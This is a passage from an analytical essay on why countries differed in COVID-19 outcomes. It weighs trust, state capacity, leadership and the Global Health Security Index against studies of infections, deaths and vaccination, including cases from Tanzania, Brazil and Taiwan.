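Trust was already linked to fewer infections by 15 October 2020, before there were vaccines for the public. It was not linked to reduced movement, so something else must explain the early result. People in trusting countries may have worn masks more often, stayed at home when ill or told contact tracers the truth about whom they had met, but the smartphone data can't show whether they did.

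Trust also had no link with deaths per infection, which suggests that it helped people avoid the virus but did little to help them survive it. This fits the idea that trust works through everyday behaviour. It fits less well with vaccination as the main channel, since vaccines reduce the risk of death after infection. However, vaccines were available for less than half of the period, which may have hidden an effect of trust through vaccination.

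### What surveys measure in an autocracy

Vietnam, a one-party state with little money, had few infections in the study period. In an article carried by the Indianapolis newspaper IBJ, Bollyky said that Vietnam should have failed by traditional standards of preparedness, and that its public's trust in government, among the highest in the world, might explain why it did not.

In the Gallup World Poll data behind the Lancet study, the share of people with confidence in their national government ranges from 15.7% to 99.3%. The highest figures may partly reflect fear of giving the wrong answer, since it is hard to believe that 99% of any country's people really trust their government.

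Fear could link reported trust to low infections in two ways. People who are afraid to criticise their government may also be afraid to break its rules, in which case the survey partly measures the state's power to intimidate. A government that frightens survey respondents may also hide infections, so that high trust and low infections appear together even if neither figure is true. China, whose government ranked as the most trusted in the Edelman polling that Kleinfeld cites, has the lowest infection rate in the Lancet study, at about 1 per 1,000.

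There are good replies to this objection. The question about interpersonal trust doesn't mention the government, so people have less reason to lie, and interpersonal trust was much more strongly linked to infections than trust in government was. Trust also mattered in groups of countries with few autocracies. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied deaths up to September 2021 in mainly advanced countries and found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths. With China added, there was little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies.

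Another approach is to control for regime type. *Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?* did this when testing political trust, on the grounds that people's answers might depend heavily on how democratic their country was. This helps if fear raises reported trust by a similar amount in all autocracies, but not if fear is much greater in some than in others.

Frame warns that people in different cultures understand trust differently, a more ordinary problem with the surveys that none of the replies solves. When asked whether "most people" can be trusted, one person may think of relatives and neighbours and another of strangers in a distant city.

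### Trust comes in a package

Bollyky and colleagues report that low interpersonal trust is closely associated with income inequality and corruption. Testing each indicator separately cannot show which matters. People who see officials taking bribes have a good reason to distrust others, and they may also have worse clinics, more crowded homes and jobs that they can't do from home. Dolan, whose reanalysis gives state capacity a larger role, put interpersonal trust, trust in government, government integrity, inequality and income into one regression. Interpersonal trust and government integrity were still associated with lower infections, but trust in government no longer was.

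In *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023) compared death rates in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. They adjusted the rates for age and for common illnesses such as diabetes, then estimated how much deaths changed when each factor they studied rose by one standard deviation.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in death rate |
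|---|---|
| Poverty | +23.3% |
| Access to good health care | −18.6% |
| People without health insurance | +16.7% |
| Years of education | −14.3% |
| Interpersonal trust | −12.9% |
| Income inequality | +11.6% |

In a state one standard deviation above average in interpersonal trust, about 50% of people say that others can be trusted, compared with 40% in the average state. Trust had a noticeable link with deaths, but a smaller one than health care did. Public health spending and the number of public health staff per person, which are closer to the bureaucracy Fukuyama had in mind, had no link with deaths. The comparison therefore favors trust over bureaucratic capacity but not over health care capacity.

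Bollyky, Castro and colleagues also tested these factors one at a time, but they caution against treating them as separate causes and describe them as "best viewed as a package of traits" of the states that did badly. Poverty, little education and poor health care are closely correlated, and low trust is correlated with them to a lesser extent.

Frame analysed American and Brazilian states up to May 2022 and found no significant effect of either kind of trust in either country. This may not contradict the other American result. Frame tested 20 indicators and used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0025. That threshold is hard to meet with only 51 American states and territories or 27 Brazilian ones, and the trust surveys had few respondents in each.

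In *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Marziali, Hogg and colleagues (2024) used a long-running national survey to score social trust in 374 counties, from 0 if nobody trusted others to 1 if everybody did. After adjustment for income, age, politics and other factors, a county with a score of 1 would have had 25 fewer reported deaths per 100,000 people by October 2021 than one with a score of 0. The typical difference between counties is 0.27, which corresponds to about 7 deaths per 100,000. That is small compared with the 372 deaths per 100,000 in the country as a whole by July 2022.

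The result may also be less certain than it looks. The regression appears to count each of the 10,963 respondents as a separate case, though people in the same county share one trust score and one death rate. With about 29 respondents per county, this could make the margin of error several times too narrow. But 29 answers give only a rough estimate of trust in a county, and that imprecision tends to make a link look weaker than it is.

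### When trust helps the virus

People who trust each other may meet more often. *Regulation and Trust* (Oksanen, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2020) covers 25 European countries up to 14 April 2020. Daily deaths were higher where people described themselves as more sociable than others of their age, and lower where they trusted institutions such as parliament and the police. Marziali and colleagues cite several studies in which higher social trust went with more deaths, and one in which it had opposite effects over time. In that study, close ties and a low sense of risk brought the first outbreak sooner, but cooperation then helped to contain it.

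People can also trust their government so much that they leave the fight against the virus to it. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* concludes that political trust may reduce people's own efforts. Social trust could lead people to keep their distance for the sake of others, but it could also make them less careful, possibly most when they doubted the government's handling of the crisis.

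Trust also does not determine which policy a government chooses. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* notes that Sweden encouraged its citizens to use their own judgement and behave responsibly, while its neighbours imposed national restrictions. Trust in institutions was high in all four Nordic countries below, on Oksanen and colleagues' scale from 0 to 50, but their early death rates differed greatly.

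| | Trust in institutions | Deaths per million by 14 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 32.3 | 26 |
| Denmark | 30.7 | 51 |
| Finland | 30.6 | 12 |
| Sweden | 28.0 | 101 |

These are early figures, and Sweden's position improved in later counts. But they show that a trusting public will cooperate with either a cautious or a relaxed policy, so how much trust helps depends on whether the government chose a good one.

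### After the first two years

The Lancet study ends in September 2021, before the omicron variant and China's exit from zero-COVID. Bulgaria shows how much the end date can matter. It had the least trust in institutions of the 25 European countries, at 10.8 out of 50. By 14 April 2020 it had reported 0.5 deaths per 100,000 people, a tenth of Denmark's rate, so a comparison of the two countries then would have suggested that distrust was harmless. By the end of July 2022 it had reported 539 per 100,000, one of the highest rates in the world and almost five times Denmark's.

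The later evidence is mixed. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) compared the German states over three years. States with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year and higher vaccination rates. But excess mortality then rose more in those states, from the first year to the second (a correlation of 0.55) and from the second to the third (0.59).

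This may be a reversal, but it could also follow from the good first year. A state that starts low has more room to rise, and protecting frail people in 2020 leaves more of them at risk in 2022. A larger increase need not mean a worse total. Germany also has only 16 states, so one or two unusual ones can shift a correlation a good deal.

### A rival to capacity, or part of it?

Tim Besley and Chris Dann, whose London School of Economics post linked higher tax revenue to lower excess deaths, argue that interpersonal trust is part of state capacity. They reason that everyone benefits when a lockdown reduces infections, but each person bears the burden of staying at home and is tempted to leave it to others. People who trust others to follow the rules are more willing to follow them too, so the government has to do less enforcement.

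A hypothetical example shows how much enforcement work trust can save. Suppose two cities each have a million people and enough officials to deal with 50,000 rule-breakers. In the first city, where trust is high, 95% of people follow the rules unprompted, and the officials can reach all the rest. In the second, where trust is low, 70% do, so the officials can reach only a sixth of the 300,000 rule-breakers. Compliance there rises to 75%, and the city would need six times as many officials to match the first. Although the two administrations are equally competent, an observer who judged them by results would think the second was weaker.

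Besley and Dann expect trust to matter most in liberal democracies, where the law limits how far the state can force compliance. An autocracy can make up for some distrust with more police, but a democracy has fewer ways to compensate. Regime type therefore plays a role that comparing average outcomes in democracies and autocracies would miss. Their evidence is a correlation between interpersonal trust and lower excess mortality, which also holds among 22 rich democracies. They concede that other differences, such as the Nordic countries' generous welfare spending, could account for it.

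Governments also earn or lose trust. If trust depends on expert and impartial officials, as Fukuyama thought, it is partly a result of competence. A 2021 survey, *Political trust in the handling of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that 61% of Danes had fairly high or very high trust in how their government was handling the crisis, compared with 42% of Swedes. Trust in institutions had been much closer in the two countries before the pandemic.

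The virus changed trust between people as well. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* reviews research which found that exposure to COVID-19 raised interpersonal trust in Italy and lowered it in China, while in Sweden both social and political trust rose. The Lancet study's trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents answered after seeing how their government and neighbours behaved in the pandemic. In countries surveyed that late, low infections may have produced trust, rather than the other way round.

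Bollyky and colleagues think governments can build trust even during an emergency, citing the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for infected people. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams made people more willing to take part in vaccine trials. Bollyky says in IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022) that trust outweighs traditional measures of health-care capacity. But training thousands of volunteers and sending them to the right households also takes considerable administrative competence.

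If competence builds trust, a regression that compares their effects has the same problem as one that compares the effects of democracy and capacity. Some of the effect attributed to trust is due to competence. The reverse can also happen, because a government that citizens trust can collect taxes and carry out its policies more easily, so experts rate it as more effective.

Trust and capacity may also depend on each other. *Does Government Trust Matter?*, a 2025 comparison of national policies, examined whether trust changed how well a government's measures worked, as well as whether it had an effect of its own. Vaccination figures for the American states suggest that people's willingness did affect how well such measures worked. In states that voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020, vaccination was higher where there were more doctors, more health spending and fewer people without insurance.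 In states that voted for the Republican candidate, none of these was associated with higher vaccination, except where people had more years of education. Many poorer countries had the opposite problem in 2021, with too few doses even for the people who wanted them.

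## How much depended on who was in charge?

A trusting public can follow a careless government as readily as a careful one, so Fukuyama counted leadership as a separate cause. The leaders he accused of denying the danger ran both democracies and autocracies, including some capable states. The United States ranked 14th on Dolan's capacity index, and Brazil had a more developed public health system than other countries with the same income, according to *Populism and health* (Fernandes and Fernandes, 2022).

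A leader's effect is easier to judge where the leader changed while the state stayed the same, as in Tanzania, or where a president openly contradicted other parts of the state, as in Brazil. A bad result under a bad leader does not prove the leader caused it, because countries differ in many other ways.

### Tanzania's change of president

Tanzania confirmed its first case on 16 March 2020. President John Magufuli's government closed schools and banned most public gatherings, but he kept churches and mosques open and said that the virus could not survive in the body of Jesus. The government stopped reporting after 509 cases and 21 deaths, according to *Contesting the crisis narrative*. Magufuli then claimed that Tanzania had eliminated the virus, and in February 2021 the health minister, Dorothy Gwajima, announced that the country would not accept vaccines.

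Magufuli died the next month. His vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over for the rest of his term, which ran to 2025 (Chatham House, *Tanzania gets second chance to confront Magufuli legacy*, 2021). There was no election, and Hassan inherited the same constitution, civil service and clinics. Policy began to change within weeks. In April Hassan said that Tanzania could not cut itself off from the world and planned an expert committee to review the response (Jerving, *In Brief*, 2021). In June the country joined COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, and its vaccination campaign began that summer. Gwajima, who had refused vaccines in February, now urged people to take them (Hamisi, Dai and Ibrahim, *Global Health Security amid COVID-19*, 2023).

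A Tanzanian minister reversed her position on vaccines soon after the president's death, which is strong evidence that he had been blocking them. Some change might have come anyway, since vaccines were becoming easier to get and international health bodies were pressing Tanzania to accept them. But such a quick reversal is hard to explain unless the president was largely responsible for the earlier refusal.

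But replacing the president did not get people vaccinated quickly. Rwegerera, Mwenesi and colleagues (2025), in *The COVID-19 Vaccination Rollout in Tanzania*, found that only 3% of mainland adults had completed their vaccination by December 2021, five months after the launch. Coverage reached 25% by May 2022 and 100% by December. The last figure is implausible, because the recorded number of vaccinated people exceeded the estimated number of adults and Rwegerera and colleagues capped coverage at 100%. They put coverage of the whole population at 52.5% in March 2023, while *Accelerating COVID-19 Vaccination Among People Living With HIV and Health Care Workers* gives about 62% for the end of 2022. Even the lower figure is a large increase in little more than a year.

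Rwegerera and colleagues attribute the acceleration to better coordination between ministries, regional officials and foreign partners. Several of them worked for the health ministry or for organisations that supported the campaign, so they have some interest in this explanation. Eligibility also changed, since the campaign gave priority to health workers, people over 45 and those with chronic illnesses until February 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in Adults*. Still, the slow start suggests that Hassan made vaccination possible and that administration then determined its pace.

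Nobody can tell from official figures how many lives the change saved. Tanzania published no counts for most of Magufuli's last year, and by March 2023 it had recorded 846 deaths in a population of about 62 million, an implausibly low rate of 1.4 per 100,000. The case therefore shows that leadership affected policy, but not how much it affected deaths.

### What Bolsonaro's statements changed

All of Brazil's state governments used their power to impose distancing rules, but President Jair Bolsonaro encouraged people to ignore them. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) studied how people responded to two events. On 15 March 2020, Bolsonaro joined a street demonstration, taking selfies and bumping fists with supporters. On the night of 24 March, in an address that every television and radio station had to carry, he said the disease would be no more than a "little flu"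 for him. Ajzenman and colleagues chose these events by measuring how much front-page space four large newspapers devoted to his attacks on distancing or his dismissals of the disease.

They measured distancing with location data from 60 million phones in 3,975 of Brazil's 5,571 municipalities. The index is the share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. They classed a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the vote in the first round of the 2018 election was above the median for its state. In simplified form, their comparison is:

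share staying home = municipality effect + day effect + b × (pro-government, after the event) + controls + error

The municipality effect removes lasting differences between municipalities, such as some towns always having more people who work from home. The day effect removes anything that affected the whole country on the same day, such as alarming news from Italy. With both removed, b is the extra change in pro-government places after Bolsonaro's intervention. The controls include state restrictions and separate daily patterns for poor and rural municipalities.

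Before the events, the share of people staying home moved almost in parallel in the two groups of municipalities. Afterwards it fell by about 1.1 percentage points in pro-government municipalities relative to the others, and the gap lasted at least a week. In-person card spending rose in the pro-government municipalities while online spending did not, so people were going out more. Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he did not attack distancing, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that just any appearance by him would have produced the gap.

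The estimated effect of 1.1 points is small next to the national change. The average share staying home rose from 25% in February to 53% in early April, so many Brazilians changed their behaviour despite their president. But the estimate measures only the gap between pro-Bolsonaro municipalities and the others. If Bolsonaro's speech reduced distancing by 2 points in his supporters' towns and 1 point elsewhere, the estimate would be 1 point and would leave out the reduction common to both. The same gap could also appear with no national effect if his opponents reacted by staying home more.

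To estimate the total effect, Ajzenman and colleagues built a model of the epidemic in which the speech made only Bolsonaro's supporters less worried. In the model, new infections nationwide after ten days were 9.2% higher than without the speech. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that opponents' fear of infection did not change. The evidence on actual cases is weaker, because testing was scarce and 95% of the daily municipal counts were zero. Reported cases did rise in pro-government places about six days after the events, which is consistent with the incubation period.

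Part of the effect could have come from crowds at the demonstrations rather than from what Bolsonaro said or did. Gagete-Miranda (2020) found in *Words can hurt* that the virus also spread faster in pro-Bolsonaro cities where no demonstration took place, which suggests that his supporters changed their behaviour.

The differences were larger over a longer period. *Investigating the ‘Bolsonaro effect’ on the spread of the Covid-19 pandemic* (Razafindrakoto, Roubaud and colleagues, 2024) followed Brazilian municipalities to the end of 2022. Places where Bolsonaro's vote share was 10 percentage points higher had about 24 more deaths per 100,000 people, roughly 9% more, after adjustment for age, poverty, housing, doctors and other factors. The estimate drops to about 6% when the model allows for vaccination and differences between states. Pro-Bolsonaro places also had less distancing and vaccination,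 but Razafindrakoto and colleagues say that their results are correlations and do not prove that he caused the deaths.

Bolsonaro's voters might have behaved this way under any president. Fernandes and Fernandes tested this. Support for the mainstream right in the 2014 election was not associated with more COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and was associated with fewer once they controlled for Bolsonaro's 2018 vote. After controls, Bolsonaro's vote also had no clear link with cases of severe respiratory disease in 2018. So neither ordinary conservatism nor a general tendency to respiratory illness explains the pattern. Distrust of science might, if it led people both to vote for Bolsonaro and to ignore health advice. The phone data are better on this point because such attitudes do not suddenly change on the day of a speech.

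None of these comparisons can capture decisions that affected the whole country equally. For example, Bolsonaro's government was slow to buy vaccines, which delayed vaccination even in towns that had voted against him. Brazil's immunisation programme, set up in 1973, then helped the country catch up, and 60% of people had received a first dose by August 2021. As in Tanzania, the leader affected when vaccination could begin on a large scale, and the state's capacity affected how fast it went.

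### Did women lead better?

In spring 2020 many commentators argued that women were handling the pandemic better than men, citing Angela Merkel in Germany and Jacinda Ardern in New Zealand. Piscopo (2020), in *Women Leaders and Pandemic Performance*, argued that the correlation was probably spurious. Nine of the 12 women then leading governments were in the wealthy global North, mostly in democracies with capable administrations, and such countries should do well whoever leads them.

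Comparing death rates in countries led by women and by men can mislead. Suppose that leaders make no difference, and that capable countries lose 20 people per 100,000 and weak ones 60. Suppose also that women lead six of the 10 capable countries but only three of the 30 weak ones. Countries led by women then average 33 deaths per 100,000 and those led by men 55, so women appear to have prevented 22 deaths per 100,000.

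Piscopo compared reported deaths up to 1 June 2020 across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries counted as high-capacity if they scored above the OECD average on at least five of six measures, including impartial administration, trust in government and low perceived corruption.

| Average deaths per 100,000 | Led by women | Led by men |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 15.9 | 16.5 |
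| High-capacity OECD countries | 18.6 | 27.9 |

Neither difference between male and female leaders is statistically significant. The first row is good evidence against the commentators because it shows hardly any gap. Piscopo describes the results in the second row as comparable, but women-led countries had a third fewer deaths. The comparison includes only six countries led by women and five led by men, so it could easily miss a real difference.

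The table also doesn't support the idea that capacity was the hidden cause. Among countries led by men, the high-capacity ones had more deaths than the OECD average for male leaders, perhaps because the virus reached Western Europe early. Piscopo is right that a country's institutions can make its leader look good, but these data don't show how much this happened in 2020. Other research also found that the leader's gender made little difference. Dionne and colleagues found no link between women leaders and deaths, and Piscopo cites research on American governors that found that gender did not affect when they told people to stay at home, with Democratic governors of both sexes acting early.

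### Seven personalist autocracies

If leaders affect pandemic performance, their effect should be largest where nobody can restrain them. *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional*, the preprint that found democracy's advantage mostly on islands, classifies seven countries as personalist autocracies, where a single ruler's authority outweighs institutions, laws and other elites, and decisions tend to be centralised and unpredictable. These seven countries averaged 229 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 160 in all other countries (p < 0.01).

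The gap falls from 69 deaths to 36 when the comparison is limited to non-island countries, which averaged 193 deaths, and it is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). The broader comparison group includes islands that kept the virus out, so about half of the original gap may reflect geography.

Seven countries are too few to settle the question. The averages adjust for age but apparently not for income or state capacity, and personalist rulers may govern weak administrations, partly because they weaken them.

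### Judging leaders after the fact

Leadership is the easiest of Fukuyama's three factors to fit to a result that is already known. A leader who resists a lockdown looks calm if deaths stay low and negligent if they rise. The praise for Merkel rested partly on Germany's 10 deaths per 100,000 by 1 June 2020, before the country's much larger second wave. Magufuli would have looked even better on official figures, which recorded 21 deaths in all of Tanzania. If "good leadership" means whatever the leaders of successful countries did, it fits any result and so cannot predict how a country will perform.

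Scoring leaders on what they said and did before anyone knew the outcome avoids judging them by their results. Ajzenman and colleagues came close to this by using newspaper front pages, rather than death counts, to choose which of Bolsonaro's actions to study. Outright denial is fairly easy to identify in advance, but most governments took the virus seriously, and it is much harder to say which of their leaders was better. Italy's government was in this group, and it did badly in 2020 despite its strict lockdown.

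Even a fair way of scoring leadership in 2020 would have had limited use for forecasting in 2019. A leader's record can give some warning, since both Trump and Bolsonaro had rejected scientific advice on other subjects before the pandemic. But forecasters also have to predict who will be in office when the crisis comes, and Tanzania's president changed suddenly during the pandemic.

### Who chooses the leader

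The other difficulty is that elections, parties and coups select leaders, and the regime determines how easily anyone can restrain or remove them. Lukashenko stayed in office in Belarus, while Trump lost the 2020 election. If voters removed Trump partly for his handling of the pandemic, then some of the apparent effect of leadership in later years is an effect of democracy. As with capacity, a regression that held leadership constant would hide this effect.

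Elections are a limited remedy for bad leadership, though, since they had also put Trump and Bolsonaro in office. Brazil's Congress opened an inquiry into the government's response in April 2021, a month after deaths had passed 3,000 a day. In October the inquiry blamed Bolsonaro above all for the federal government's mistakes, but he served out his term. Magufuli won re-election in October 2020 after years of restrictions on the opposition and the press, while his government was still denying that the virus was in the country.

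Regimes differed more clearly in what others could do while a denialist was in power. The governments of Tanzania and Brazil both stopped publishing Covid-19 figures. Tanzania resumed official counts only after Magufuli's death. In Brazil, news organisations took over the daily death count, governors and mayors kept their own restrictions, and the Supreme Court often ruled against the president.

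## Could the results have been predicted before the pandemic?

Forecasters in 2019 could already study countries' laws, laboratories and emergency plans, although they could not have known that Tanzania would change presidents in the middle of a pandemic. On 24 October 2019, about two months before health workers in Wuhan raised the alarm, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scored almost every country on all three.

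Most researchers who study pandemic performance start with the death rates and look for national characteristics that match them. The index scores were set before anyone knew the death rates, so they offer a rare test of whether the results could have been predicted.

### What the index scored

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding rapidly, treating the sick and protecting health workers, complying with international norms, and the "risk environment". The last category covers political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable, such as an ineffective government.

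The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020).

The researchers used only public information, so a country could earn points for a published plan it could not carry out. The makers acknowledged at the launch that most countries had not shown their systems would work in a crisis. Fewer than 5% required a test of their emergency operations centre at least once a year.

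In 2020, as the American response faltered, the index's makers wrote on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* blog that first place did not mean adequate preparation, and pointed to weaknesses that the index had recorded. The United States ranked 175th of 195 for access to health care and scored zero for public confidence in government, which meant that less than a quarter of the public had confidence. These were useful warnings, and the second is close to one of Fukuyama's three factors. But excellent laboratories and disease surveillance could make up for these weaknesses in the overall score, so a country whose people did not trust the government could still come first.

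### From a wrong prediction to a right one

In 2020 Aitken and colleagues reported that the Global Health Security Index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "but in the opposite direction", with more infections and deaths in countries it rated better prepared. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues found the same for reported deaths. However, high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to record a larger share of their deaths, which may partly explain the pattern.

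Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They divided IHME's estimate of each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. A ratio above 1 means a country did worse than the United States after adjusting for age.

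Suppose, with invented figures, that the American rate is 1% for people over 65 and 0.1% for everyone else. At those rates, a young country of 10 million, with 1 million people over 65, would have 19,000 deaths. An older country of the same size, with 2 million people over 65, would have 28,000. If the young country actually has 24,000 excess deaths and the older one 28,000, the older country has lost more people, but its ratio of excess to expected deaths is 1.0 and the young country's is 1.26.

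Before this adjustment, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths, though the correlation (0.11) could easily be due to chance. After it, they had fewer (a correlation of −0.39). Among countries with the same income per person, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. For the young country in the example, that would be about 4,000 fewer deaths.

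Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index for their main test. Its makers had already seen more than a year of the pandemic, so that test was not a forecast. They got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition, which counts as a prediction because it was made before the pandemic.

The link with the overall score disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used death estimates from WHO or The Economist instead of IHME. The sources differ most for countries that scored below 40, where IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on deaths that weak states reported, which is plausible. But IHME's model uses health care quality as an input, so this test is also partly circular. Three of the eight authors also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had an interest in vindicating its index.

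### Was the index only measuring wealth?

Jang and colleagues avoided relying on modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries, mostly well-off, with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores on the 2021 index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weak from 2022 to 2024. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link mostly faded in 2020 and 2021 too, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

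An index score can be linked to deaths across all countries but not within each group, because the groups differ. Imagine ten rich countries that score about 60 and have 5% excess deaths, and ten emerging ones that score about 45 and have 20%. Within each group, the score is unrelated to deaths. A line fitted through all twenty would still make each extra point appear to prevent one percentage point of excess deaths. The real groups differed in this way, with average scores of 57.9 for advanced economies and 47.4 for emerging ones.

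A forecaster who knew only which countries were rich would therefore have done about as well as one who had the index. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because splitting 59 countries leaves few in each group, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit from preparation. Ledesma and colleagues found that the link remained after adjusting for income, but their sample includes many poor countries that did not count their deaths.

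The *Lancet* study had also found no significant link with preparedness. In *Is It Possible to Prepare for a Pandemic?* (2022), the economists Robert Omberg and Alex Tabarrok compared the index's components with infections, deaths and excess deaths, and found that almost none predicted a better outcome. General state capacity was one of the few things that seemed to help, though the results were mixed.

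### The parts that did predict something

The index contains both good and bad predictors. Ledesma and colleagues found these correlations with their age-adjusted death ratio, where a more negative number means that high scorers did better.

| Score | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment, the category that includes it | −0.59 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
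| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.26 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The single rating for government effectiveness was a better predictor than the whole index. The items that sound most relevant to a pandemic, such as the number of trained epidemiologists and the arrangements for running an emergency response, were the worst predictors. The risk environment was the only category still linked with deaths when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the estimates from WHO and The Economist. Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one regression and likewise found that the risk environment mattered most in 2021. Early detection was the only other category with a significant link.

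These results support the idea that general competence matters more than specific preparation, but they partly reflect hindsight. The index's category weights date from 2019, when nobody announced that the risk environment would matter most, and a forecaster could have made a reasonable case for laboratories or hospital beds. Even a forecaster who had chosen government effectiveness would have accounted for only 36% of the variation in the death ratio (0.60²), which is enough to sort countries into rough groups but not to predict which of two well-run countries will do better.

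The forecast for a single country could be far off. Among the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study, the United States had the highest index score but the 41st-lowest death ratio. Its risk environment rank, 30th, was closer to the actual result but still too favorable.

Capacity also changed after the scores came out. The GHS Index team's review of its 2019 edition found that countries had built up capacity "on the fly", and that the importance of some kinds of preparation, such as a strong epidemiology workforce, varied during the pandemic. A 2019 score can't include what a government learned in 2020, which may have mattered most in countries that started with the least capacity. The review also linked excess deaths to social polarization, social cohesion and perceived corruption.

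### Good at one task, bad at another

Giving each country a single score also assumes that a government that does one part of the job well will do the rest well. Vaccination in 2021 contradicts this. In March, the United States had 4% of the world's population, 20% of its recorded COVID-19 deaths and nearly 30% of the vaccine doses given by then, according to Axios (2021). Axios likewise described the United Kingdom as devastated by the pandemic but far ahead of most other countries on vaccines. The British government had signed contracts with manufacturers before regulators approved their products, and the country was the first to deploy an approved vaccine, according to The Guardian's *Wealthy countries have vaccinated far more people against Covid than poorer ones* (2022).

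Taiwan had done much better at keeping the virus out. It had about 400 confirmed cases by mid-April 2020, when the United States was recording more than 30,000 infections a day (ASIS International, *Prevention Fatigue Exacerbates COVID-19 Spike in Taiwan*), and it went eight straight months of that year without local transmission, according to RACGP, the Australian family doctors' college. But on 27 May 2021, only 1.3% of its people had received a first dose (Yang, 2021, *Why are Taiwanese skeptical of Chinese vaccines?*). An outbreak that began that month raised its total from about 1,200 cases to 11,000 during June.

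Japan, which the pandemic had also hit less hard, had fully vaccinated about 1% of its population ten weeks before the Tokyo Olympics, according to the Daily Journal. Ranking these four countries by containment in 2020 would give almost the reverse order of ranking them by vaccination in the spring of 2021.

Part of the reason is that containment and early vaccination require different capabilities. To contain the virus, a government has to control its borders, trace contacts and get people to wear masks, and Taiwan had prepared for this since SARS. To vaccinate early, it needs contracts, quick regulators and, ideally, factories. The United States has some of the world's largest vaccine manufacturing capacity, whereas Taiwan was waiting for ten million doses it had ordered from AstraZeneca. The Council on Foreign Relations blamed the delay on European export rules and production problems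 at the company's Asian partner.

Taiwan's government may also have ordered vaccines late. The head of a vaccine policy project at a Taiwanese think tank told the South China Morning Post that it had placed its orders four to five months later than other governments. Both explanations could be true, since countries that order late suffer most when supplies run short.

Urgency explains much of the rest. Governments facing heavy losses rushed through emergency approvals and delayed second doses to give more people a first. Those that had contained the virus had less reason to take risks. South Korean officials at first favored waiting, saying their outbreak was not as bad as America's or Europe's (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Wealthy nations once lauded as successes lag in coronavirus vaccinations*), and half of South Koreans also wanted to see how vaccination went elsewhere. A commentator in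 The Japan Times (2021) called this a paradox, because success had made East Asian countries less aware of the threat. If so, failing to contain the virus helped countries with vaccination.

Japan soon showed that it had the ability to vaccinate people. By 18 August 2021 it had fully vaccinated 40% of its population, up from about 1% about three months earlier, according to TechNewsLit (2021). The United States was at 51% and the United Kingdom at 60%. Japan had much the same civil service and hospitals in August as in May, so supply, approvals and political attention must account for most of the change.

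The American lead in vaccination did not last. By July 2022 the United States had fully vaccinated 67% of its people, against 75% in the United Kingdom, 79% in Brazil and 90% in Chile. Rwanda, a low-income country, had reached 65%. American companies and officials had been very good at making vaccines and getting them to clinics, but they were less successful at persuading people to take them.

### One general trait or many skills?

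Looking at only four countries makes performance seem less predictable than it is, because all four are rich and capable. *The impact of state capacity on the cross-country variations in COVID-19 vaccination* (Tevdovski, Jolakoski and Stojkoski, 2022) covers 128 countries up to 31 March 2021. By then, 160 of the 204 countries with data had begun vaccinating. In 91 countries the total was still below 10 doses per 100 people, while 13 had passed 50.

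Tevdovski and colleagues analyzed vaccination in two steps, because no one can observe how quickly a country without vaccines would have used them. They first estimated what made a country likely to have started vaccinating. They then estimated what made vaccination faster among the countries that had started, correcting for the fact that these were not a random sample.

Getting vaccines depended on "soft power", a country's ability to influence others without force. The soft power index counts foreign aid, tourism, patents and scientific articles, among other things, so it may partly reflect the size of a country's economy and its scientific output. Government effectiveness predicted how fast countries vaccinated. In the fullest model, a country one point higher on the World Bank's effectiveness scale, roughly the typical gap between countries, had given about 2.3 times as many doses per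 person as a similar country that had started on the same day (margin of error about 1.4 to 3.8 times). Income and health spending had no clear link with speed.

The same general quality was associated with faster vaccination and, in Ledesma and colleagues' data, with fewer deaths. Auerbach and her co-authors found that more capable American states also had fewer excess deaths and vaccinated people sooner. These findings are good evidence that part of state capacity is general.

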